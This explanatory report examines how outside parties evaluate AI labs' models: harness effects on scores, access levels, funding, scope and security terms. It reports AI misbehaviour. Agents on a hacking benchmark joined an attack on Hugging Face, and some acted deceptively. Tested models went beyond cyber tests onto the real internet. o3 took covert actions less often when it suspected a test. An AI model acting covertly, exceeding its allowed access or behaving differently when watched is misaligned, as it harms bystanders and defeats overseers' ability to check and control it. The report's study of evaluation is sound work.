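# Who Controls the Harness When an Outside Party Re-runs an AI Lab's Evaluations

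## What a harness is, and the decisions that make up an outside evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator gives the model tasks, records what it does and scores the results. The lab that developed the model usually runs these tests first and publishes the results. Outside evaluators, who may work for a nonprofit, a company, a university or a government, then check the lab's results or run their own tests. The score depends not only on the model but also on the prompts, tools, control programs, spending limits and grading rules, and the lab often decides some of these even in an outside evaluation.

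### One test, three scores

The effect appears even when nobody would gain from it. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, kept a public ranking of open models. Users noticed that the ranking's MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models were much lower than those in Meta's own paper. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

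Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software used to run MMLU. Three groups had each written their own program: the Berkeley team that created the test, a Stanford group whose program is called HELM, and the nonprofit EleutherAI, whose program the ranking used. Hugging Face ran all three on the same models.

| Model | Berkeley | Stanford | EleutherAI |
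|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

Falcon-40B ranks third in the first two columns and first in the last. Under the Berkeley and Stanford programs, GPT-NeoX-20B scores barely above 0.25, the score expected from guessing. It scores higher under EleutherAI's program.

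The prompts differed only slightly. Stanford and EleutherAI put the word "Question:" before each question; EleutherAI also added "Choices:" and left out an opening line that named the subject. The scoring differed more. Berkeley's program compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, so a model whose most likely next word was "Zygote" still earned the point if the right letter was more probable than the other three. Stanford's program took the most likely next word as the answer, so it marked "Zygote" wrong. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. Since the Berkeley and Stanford scores nearly agree for the LLaMA models, the whole-answer comparison probably caused most of the drop, though Hugging Face did not test prompt and scoring separately.

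EleutherAI's contributors rewrote their program to match the original. After that, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found MMLU scores hard to compare. In response, the Stanford group created a leaderboard that used standard prompts, and published every raw prompt and prediction.

### Harness and scaffold

The harness is everything around the model that lets it attempt a task: prompts, tools, control code, memory and retries. (EleutherAI uses the term more broadly for its "evaluation harness", which also includes scoring.) For a multiple-choice question, the harness is little more than a prompt template. Harnesses became more elaborate once evaluators began to test models as agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps.

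The scaffold is the part of the harness that runs the model as an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop it runs. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task, the list of tools and the history so far, and the model replies. The scaffold then classifies the reply as a final answer, a tool request or a malformed string, runs any requested tool, shortens the history when it grows too long, and decides whether to continue. The model keeps nothing between steps except what the scaffold includes in the next prompt, so a good model will fail at tasks it could otherwise do if the scaffold drops the wrong part of the history.

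CORE-Bench shows how large the effect can be. It gives an agent the code behind a published scientific paper, which the agent must install, run and answer questions about. In late 2025 the Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and it scored 78%. That score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading faults, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The Claude Code run cost $87, against $169 for the standard scaffold on the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. The leaderboard's page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, also lists a score of 33% in a second Princeton scaffold.

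The older Claude Opus 4.1, however, did better in Princeton's scaffold, scoring 51% compared with 42% in Claude Code. The team did not know why, but suggested that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hindered stronger ones.

How far this generalises is disputed. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a study of public submissions to the coding test SWE-bench, is consistent with this. The median range in scores was 15.6 percentage points for the same model in different scaffolds and 12.0 points for different models in the same scaffold. But the teams put unequal effort into their submissions, and even repeat entries of the same model in the same scaffold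 differed by a median of 5.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote that a grid of models and harnesses in which the model mattered more would refute their claim. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) contains a small grid of this sort, with three models, three scaffolds and 642 coding tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. Both figures are small because the tasks themselves and chance account for most of the variance. Converted to scores, they amount to a standard deviation of at most about eight points between models and three between scaffolds. The scaffold did affect token use, however. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold as in another. The two sets of findings may be compatible. Competent general-purpose scaffolds could be roughly interchangeable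 with each other but not with a scaffold that a lab has tuned its model for, and the second comparison is often the relevant one in an outside evaluation.

The purpose of the score also matters. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 benchmarks and estimated how well their rankings would hold up under fresh conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking rises only to M / (M + F/n), where M is the variance between models, F is the variance that arises because particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds tried. Adding tasks does not reduce F, and in these data even an infinite number would have raised reliability by about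 0.10 at most. An outsider who wants to know whether a score is due to the model or the scaffold therefore has to change the scaffold.

### What else the evaluator has to fix

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Weak elicitation produces a low score that reflects the evaluator's work more than the model's ability. The budget is the limit on the tokens, attempts, money and running time the model may use on each task.

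Labs save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the checkpoint an outsider tests may not be the one the lab releases. The outsider usually has no copy of the model and works through an API, an interface that sends prompts to the model on the lab's machines and returns its replies.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access for outside evaluators, using names borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or its raw reasoning, the unedited intermediate text that labs usually hide or summarise. White-box access adds the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and all its internal activity. The evaluator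 can then search for the mechanism behind a behaviour, or retrain the model to see whether a dormant ability surfaces. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and similar material.

An evaluator's level of access limits the choice of method. Two of the three ways of scoring MMLU need the model's word probabilities, and Hugging Face pointed out that the APIs of closed models do not always expose them. Someone testing such a model may have to use Stanford's method, even if the lab used another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

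### Three things called external evaluation

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm a lab's safety claims or add evidence to them. This description covers at least three different exercises.

An evaluator can repeat the lab's test in the lab's setup, with the same questions, harness, budget and scoring. A matching score shows that the lab reported its result correctly, but not that the setup was sound, because the repeat would have the same faults. Nine CORE-Bench tasks turned out to be faulty, eight in their grading and one because its data had gone offline. A second team using the same grader would have reproduced the wrong score.

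The evaluator can also keep the lab's questions but use a different harness. Agreement then means more, because the result held under different conditions. Epoch AI reports that labs' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question multiple-choice test, match independent runs. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a lower outside score alone doesn't show whether the lab fitted its harness to the test or the outsider failed to bring out the model's full ability. Princeton's 42% was an outside score. According to its change log for *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI significantly raised models' performance in February 2026 by upgrading its own scaffold, test environments and token limits.

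Finally, the evaluator can run a different test. This can reveal an ability or behaviour that the lab never looked for, but it can't confirm or refute the lab's figure, because the questions have changed along with everything else. The best-known example is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured as the time a skilled human would need. The nonprofit METR, which invented the measure, runs the same tasks with a small set of scaffolds on models from different labs, so its results can be compared with each other but with few other results.

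### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free tokens from them. Apollo Research specialises in testing models for deception. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with over 100 technical staff that tests models before and after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the American government with far fewer resources. Epoch AI runs public benchmarks on many labs' models and collates the results. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing* and focuses on how audits of labs should work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field has only a few hundred full-time staff dedicated to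 safety evaluation.

### The decisions, in order

An outside evaluation consists of seven decisions. The lab can end up making any of them, sometimes because it insists and sometimes because the model runs on its machines.

1. Who evaluates, and on what scope. The lab issues the invitation, and the two sides settle the scope in a contract that, Brundage and colleagues report, outsiders rarely get to see.
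2. Which model. The lab chooses the checkpoint behind the API. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, as it stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).
3. Which questions. The lab can supply them: when the UK institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, it used harmful requests that OpenAI had provided.
4. Which harness. The lab can recommend its own or ask for it, as OpenAI did in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) when it asked for at least a baseline run in Codex, its coding agent.
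5. What budget. The lab sets the rate limits, often donates the tokens, and fixes the testing window, the calendar time during which the evaluator has access. Brundage and colleagues found that it rarely exceeds a few weeks and often shrinks to days.
6. What scoring. The lab can hand over grading code along with its questions, and it controls the raw reasoning that might show whether a model solved a task or found a trick.
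7. What the evaluator may publish. The contract can give the lab a say over the report, and an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to be tactful even where the contract is silent.

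## Choosing and paying the evaluator, and agreeing the scope

Labs mostly choose their own outside evaluators. In Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before co-founding AVERI, says that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules". Letting a lab choose has practical advantages. The lab can pick people it trusts with the secrets of an unreleased product, and it knows which risks its own staff are least able to judge. But it can also pass over an evaluator whose last report it disliked, and evaluators know this when they write their reports.

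Government institutes do not compete for a lab's business in the same way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, works through voluntary testing agreements, so the labs still decide whether to give it access.

Brundage expects that insurers, investors and large corporate customers may start to demand audits. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit, since it pays when the findings are wrong, though it will care mostly about the losses it covers. Those who demand an audit may also not get to choose the auditor, since companies whose investors insist on audited accounts generally still pick the accounting firm themselves.

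### Cash, credits and donations

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either with direct payment or by subsidising their use of its models, usually through API credits. It says that some decline and that no payment depends on the results. That rules out paying for a favourable result, but assessors may still be influenced by the hope of another contract. The argument for paying is that skilled testing is expensive and a field that depends on donations may stay small. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges the companies it works with because free work would subsidise them.

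Irregular, a firm that tests models for cybersecurity risks, calls the labs its customers. After some of its tests went wrong in the summer of 2026, it waited to publish an account until the affected customers had given theirs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the timing to respect for their processes. The delay may have been reasonable, but it shows that a paid evaluator has to consider its customers' timetable.

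METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. It lists foundations, individual donors and the UK institute among its funders, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. AVERI accepts API credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), yet it has taken donations from current and former lab employees below executive level. Brundage argues that these people know what happens inside the labs and want more accountability. The argument for METR's stricter rule is that lab employees often own shares in the company being tested. The stakes are lower for AVERI because it is mainly a think tank and plans only pilot audits. Brundage also writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no single donor supplies most of its money.

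Some test-makers take money from labs. The foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks accepted its first donations from AI labs in 2025, to improve its next test. It said the funds would not influence its testing or its checking of scores (ARC Prize, 2025).

Refusing lab money makes it harder for an evaluator to recruit, because it competes with the labs for staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, given what AI companies were offering. That limit has probably eased since then. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted when it launched in January.

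Philanthropy doesn't make evaluators fully independent of the industry, either. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports both AVERI and the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Next Web concludes that independent scrutiny of AI has come to depend on AI companies' valuations. But this dependence seems weaker than dependence on a contract, because a lab can withdraw work from just the evaluator that displeases it, while a fall in valuations would hurt all evaluators together.

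Evaluators depend on labs more for access than for free credits, which add to the dependence mainly when an evaluator's budget is small. METR spent roughly $400,000 in OpenAI credits during six days of work in July and August 2026. That is most of what AVERI would budget for one employee for a year, which is about $464,000 based on its target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years. Credits can't pay salaries, though, and they presumably cost the lab less than their list price. Along with the credits, METR got a rate limit that rose to ten times its initial level and a version of the model without its cyber safeguards. METR could probably have paid for the tokens itself, but even an evaluator paying full price would need the lab's permission for the higher limit and the modified model.

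A general rule that gave every qualified evaluator credits on the same terms could stop labs from using them as a favour. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, labs whose models could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access.

### Letting the lab pay but not choose

A more thorough remedy is to separate payment from selection. Labs would pay into a common fund, and a regulator, standards body or other third party would hold the money, choose the evaluator and fix the fee before anyone saw a result. Labs would still pay for testing their products, but evaluators would earn nothing by pleasing them.

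The best evidence for such a system comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to move 233 of 473 plants, chosen by lottery, to a new system for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeats.

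Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Even auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people. Pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

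AI evaluators can have the same motive, since one who hopes to test the next model is in much the same position as an auditor who hopes for next year's fee. There is no comparable evidence of AI evaluators inventing results, though, and pressure would more likely affect what they agree to leave out and how they word a finding. The repeat measurements would partly work for AI, since a second evaluator could re-run a sample of the tasks if the lab kept the same checkpoint available. Brundage would like an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that inspects the work of financial auditors. The AI version would have the power to fine evaluators or withdraw their accreditation.

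Paying for accuracy is harder to copy for AI evaluations. An instrument can measure the true concentration of dust in a chimney, but a model's score depends on the harness. The same Claude model scored 42% in one competent team's scaffold and 78% in another. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to use the same harness as everyone else, and their results would share its faults.

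Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. The field is small, and a specialist in model deception can't replace one in cybersecurity. A draw among three or four qualified teams in each specialty might work. The Gujarat experiment also changed a system in which audits were already compulsory and the regulator could punish plants. Where outside testing is voluntary, a lab that dislikes its assigned evaluator can decline.

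The experiment also introduced most of the changes together, so its results can't show how much taking away a lab's choice of evaluator would achieve without the central fund and the repeat measurements.

### How wide to draw the scope

OpenAI agrees different scopes for different purposes. In the most open arrangement, an outside team uses its own methods to test an ability such as cyberattack or long autonomous work. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the lab's method and results without repeating the tests. OpenAI also invites subject experts to try a model on problems from their own field and score how much it helps.

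OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone would be able to retrain them, so OpenAI retrained them itself to see how dangerous they could become. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the retraining process, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This was a sensible use of scarce expertise, but OpenAI still controlled every run. Open-ended testing can find a problem nobody at the lab thought of, but it requires more time and more access.

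The lab's influence on scope is usually hard to see. One of OpenAI's sample clauses, for example, bars an assessor from disclosing the terms of the agreement. The influence was easier to see in an investigation in the summer of 2026.

### The summer 2026 investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. On July 28 METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such an incident, and the next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, then worked on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges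 independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal.

| | METR's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Two days planned, six in the end |
| Models | Ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 285 transcripts at first, about 1,300 by the end |
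| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Origin of the behaviour in training | Included | Excluded |
| Whether it formed part of a wider pattern | Included | Excluded |

METR had acknowledged that a narrower first investigation could provide basic facts sooner, and this investigation was narrow. The original plan covered July 29 to 31. OpenAI invited the team back on August 5 and 6, after the team questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and again on August 15 and 16, after the team noted in its second draft that the data were incomplete.

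OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on the first date, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The period excluded related behaviour during training, which had begun in May, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

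The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, but its answer could move some of the blame from the model to the test. METR found that ExploitGym probably had contributed, because perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit as instructed. The seven questions did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes were adequate.

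The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. For the first two visits it worked from transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it had a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. METR checked this set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had sent them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The team never had access to the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

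Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The team used the free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model, do most of the reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no instance of the model lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. METR said the work would have been infeasible in the time without AI help. A longer investigation, or a second model from another lab, might have reduced the problem.

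OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited METR's published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. The private version had contained more than a hundred, and METR paraphrased some of the others for publication. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

Some readers criticised the terms, objecting to the excluded dates and topics and to a team they thought far too small. Others disliked the use of a model to investigate copies of itself. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could edit out what it disliked and stop offering access or credits, but thought the investigators had done good work with what they had. Another defended OpenAI, noting that it had let the team return twice.

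METR acknowledged in the report that it relies on good relationships with companies and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. Both affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It nevertheless wrote that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions", and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data.

The complaint about scope has held up better than the complaint about data. METR's objections to the data led OpenAI to supply more, and METR could test whether the new set was complete, but the excluded topics stayed out of scope. The report therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did during one week in July, but very little about how they became disposed to do it. Readers can see this gap because METR had published its list of questions before negotiating. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

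### Security conditions

An unreleased model could also leak through an outside evaluator. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Their framework compares these risks across six types of access and assigns each safeguard to the lab, the evaluator or both. They wrote it after workshops that included lab staff, with support from Google. They describe a stalemate in which labs restrict access over security worries, leaving evaluators without the information they need. The first recommendation on the web page for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

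METR has done a lot to address such worries. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its replies, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR has also obtained a SOC 2 Type I certification, an outside accountant's report on the design of its security controls.

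METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Protecting sensitive information takes staff and money, which favours established evaluators over a university group that wants to test one model. It also restricts what evaluators can say. METR tells its staff not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no lab is close to a certain ability, except in official statements.

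Labs gained a stronger argument for controls in summer 2026, when models being tested by two outside evaluators acted on the real internet. OpenAI (2026) described both cases on August 4 in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access to match the conditions of a real attack. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. At Irregular, the other evaluator, a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

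OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing, covering how it agrees scope, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, login details, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Three days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised outside testers "recommended security controls" for riskier evaluations, but neither announcement set binding rules.

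Such conditions protect secrets and bystanders, but they also change the harness when they restrict internet access, which is one of its tools. Irregular argues that cyber tests without internet access can become unrealistic, because real attackers use it. A lab that refuses access on security grounds may therefore also lower the score, and the evaluator should report the refusal alongside the result. Labs may not be better than evaluators at judging the security risk, since the attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself. Rather than leave the decision to the lab, an agreement could set the level of isolation for each class of test in advance and name who may stop a run.

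### Legal protection and the safe harbour proposal

Researchers can also test a public model without an invitation. Their only contract with the lab is then its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, though safety research often requires such attempts. The lab can suspend a researcher's account in the middle of a study, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit under computer-misuse or copyright law. The terms can discourage testing even if the lab never sues anyone, because a cautious university lawyer will take them literally.

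*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labs make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the lab promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension. To provide it, the lab could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or offer a fair appeal against suspension. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to take legal action against people who find and report bugs responsibly.

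Someone with bad intentions could claim to be doing research, so the proposal ties legal protection to conduct the lab can judge afterwards, namely whether the person reported the flaw, protected other users' privacy and avoided harm. Protecting accounts is harder because a lab's automatic filters have to act before anyone knows the user's motive. Vetting researchers in advance helps mainly those backed by an institution.

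A safe harbour would widen the choice of evaluators, since people could test a released model without waiting for the lab to pick them. It would not give them access to unreleased models or raw reasoning. Evaluators who do get that access face a different legal risk, breach of contract. OpenAI's sample terms treat the evaluator's own work product as confidential, along with the outputs of unreleased models. Another OpenAI sample clause ends the confidentiality duty after two years, except for trade secrets. An evaluator can ask for exceptions before signing, as METR did when it secured the right to describe its terms. Brundage wants the law to protect auditors who find "things that companies don't want to hear about".

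## Checking which model the interface serves

After the two sides sign an agreement, the lab usually gives the evaluator an API key and the name of a model. The evaluator has to trust what the lab says about what produces the replies.

A lab can keep training a model until shortly before launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model can change significantly in 20 business days, which the European Union's code of practice describes as adequate for most evaluations. A longer testing window allows better tests but makes it more likely that the evaluator's results will be for an outdated version.

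The lab may also run safeguards that the evaluator can't see, such as classifiers, which block certain prompts or replies, and a system prompt, which is an instruction placed ahead of everything the user writes. If a model doesn't complete a hacking task, it may lack the skill, a classifier may have blocked the exchange, or the lab may have instructed it to refuse in the system prompt. These can look the same to the evaluator, but only a lack of skill would still protect people if an attacker got past the safeguards.

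A lab can also save money through quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely, or change the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. These settings can change midway through testing while the model's name stays the same, often without bad intent. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a busy provider may send some requests to another version to balance the load.

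### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that a lab can offer (AL1 to AL3). Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and includes everything in the level before.

| Level | What the lab provides | What an evaluator can find | What the evaluator can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including to several checkpoints and a version without safety training; raw reasoning; a way to turn filters off; the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Obvious vulnerabilities; whether a failure was really a refusal | Backdoors; abilities that the evaluator's prompts fail to draw out |
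| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; control over sampling; a description of the lab's own test methods | Harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed; more precise scores | Behaviour that appears only when someone examines or alters the model's internal activity |
| AL3 | All internal activity; the lab's full test reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data | Internal signs that the model recognises a test or is hiding an ability | Anything that current tools cannot read from internal activity |

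The last column lists false negatives, which are dangers that the evaluation misses. AL1 leaves the most, because an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users might type. For instance, an evaluator is unlikely to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, by chance. At AL2, word probabilities make scores more precise. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, the evaluator can read that from one reply instead of asking the question a hundred times to estimate it.

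Even AL1 gives an evaluator more than a bare API key does. It would settle most doubts about checkpoints and safeguards if the lab answers truthfully. But the information at this level can be limited. In one METR evaluation, OpenAI only attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results.

Charnock and colleagues read the code of practice as requiring at least AL1, and think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading labs. Labs have already offered most of AL2's main tools at some point, including retraining and word probabilities. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's white-box methods on a closed model.

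### Apollo's case for looking inside

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, argues that black-box tests of deception are losing their value because models increasingly recognise tests. A deceptive model with this evaluation awareness could behave well in the test and differently after release.

Apollo's best evidence comes from an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning may disturb its behaviour in other ways, but both results suggest that o3 takes fewer covert actions when it suspects a test. The first also suggests that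 an ordinary test could miss almost half of those actions. An outsider with only black-box access could not have run this experiment.

Reading the raw reasoning helps only if the model mentions its suspicion that it is being evaluated. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model did so in 0.8% of cases, whereas tools that read its internal activity detected evaluation awareness in 6.5%. When Anthropic dampened the internal signals linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The exact rates depend on imperfect tools, but they suggest that an evaluator who sees only text will miss many cases of evaluation awareness.

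Apollo therefore wants evaluators to be able to read the model's raw reasoning, retrain it, test versions with fewer safeguards and examine its internal activity. If a lab has its own method for reducing evaluation awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it too. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the lab's internal evaluators used, unless the lab can show that they don't need it. This rule would be fairly easy to apply, because labs often describe their internal methods when they release a model. Apollo would benefit from the rule, but much of its evidence comes from the labs' own reports.

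Parity for a single checkpoint would not show how a behaviour arose. An evaluator who could test checkpoints from several points in training might see when the behaviour first appeared, which would help separate a lasting disposition from a quirk of the final version. METR's summer 2026 investigation at OpenAI had to leave this question out.

### The security objections

Charnock and colleagues favour more access, but they also set out the main reasons labs limit it. Word probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, including its size. Internal activity reveals more, perhaps enough to reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who retrain a model or probe its filters also produce a record of how to get past its safeguards, which could help criminals if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several labs may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Providing access also takes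 up staff time.

Cai and colleagues report that several API providers removed or restricted a feature for adjusting word probabilities after researchers showed that it exposed the model's full set of probabilities. These changes protected trade secrets but also took a tool away from honest testers.

Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of the risk by keeping the weights on their own machines, giving evaluators temporary accounts, or having them work on site. Secure enclaves, sealed hardware that runs a computation without exposing it, may eventually help too. These answers are more convincing for AL2 than for AL3, because labs have some experience with AL2's tools. Apollo accepts that white-box access needs new infrastructure and leaves the details to others.

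### Llama 4 and Reflection 70B

A well-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one occurred on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Users vote for the better of two anonymous replies to their prompt, and LMArena turns the votes into a chess-style rating. On April 5, 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick and reported a rating of 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. That rating was for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

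In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. Meta had also disclosed the experimental version in its announcement, but a reader who saw only the rating would still have badly misjudged the downloadable version.

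In the run-up to Llama 4, Meta also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The paper showed that a company's published score will be inflated if it can test many variants and publish only the best result. If all 27 variants were equally good and chance gave each rating a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller competitor that felt the leaderboard had treated it unfairly, but that doesn't affect this calculation.

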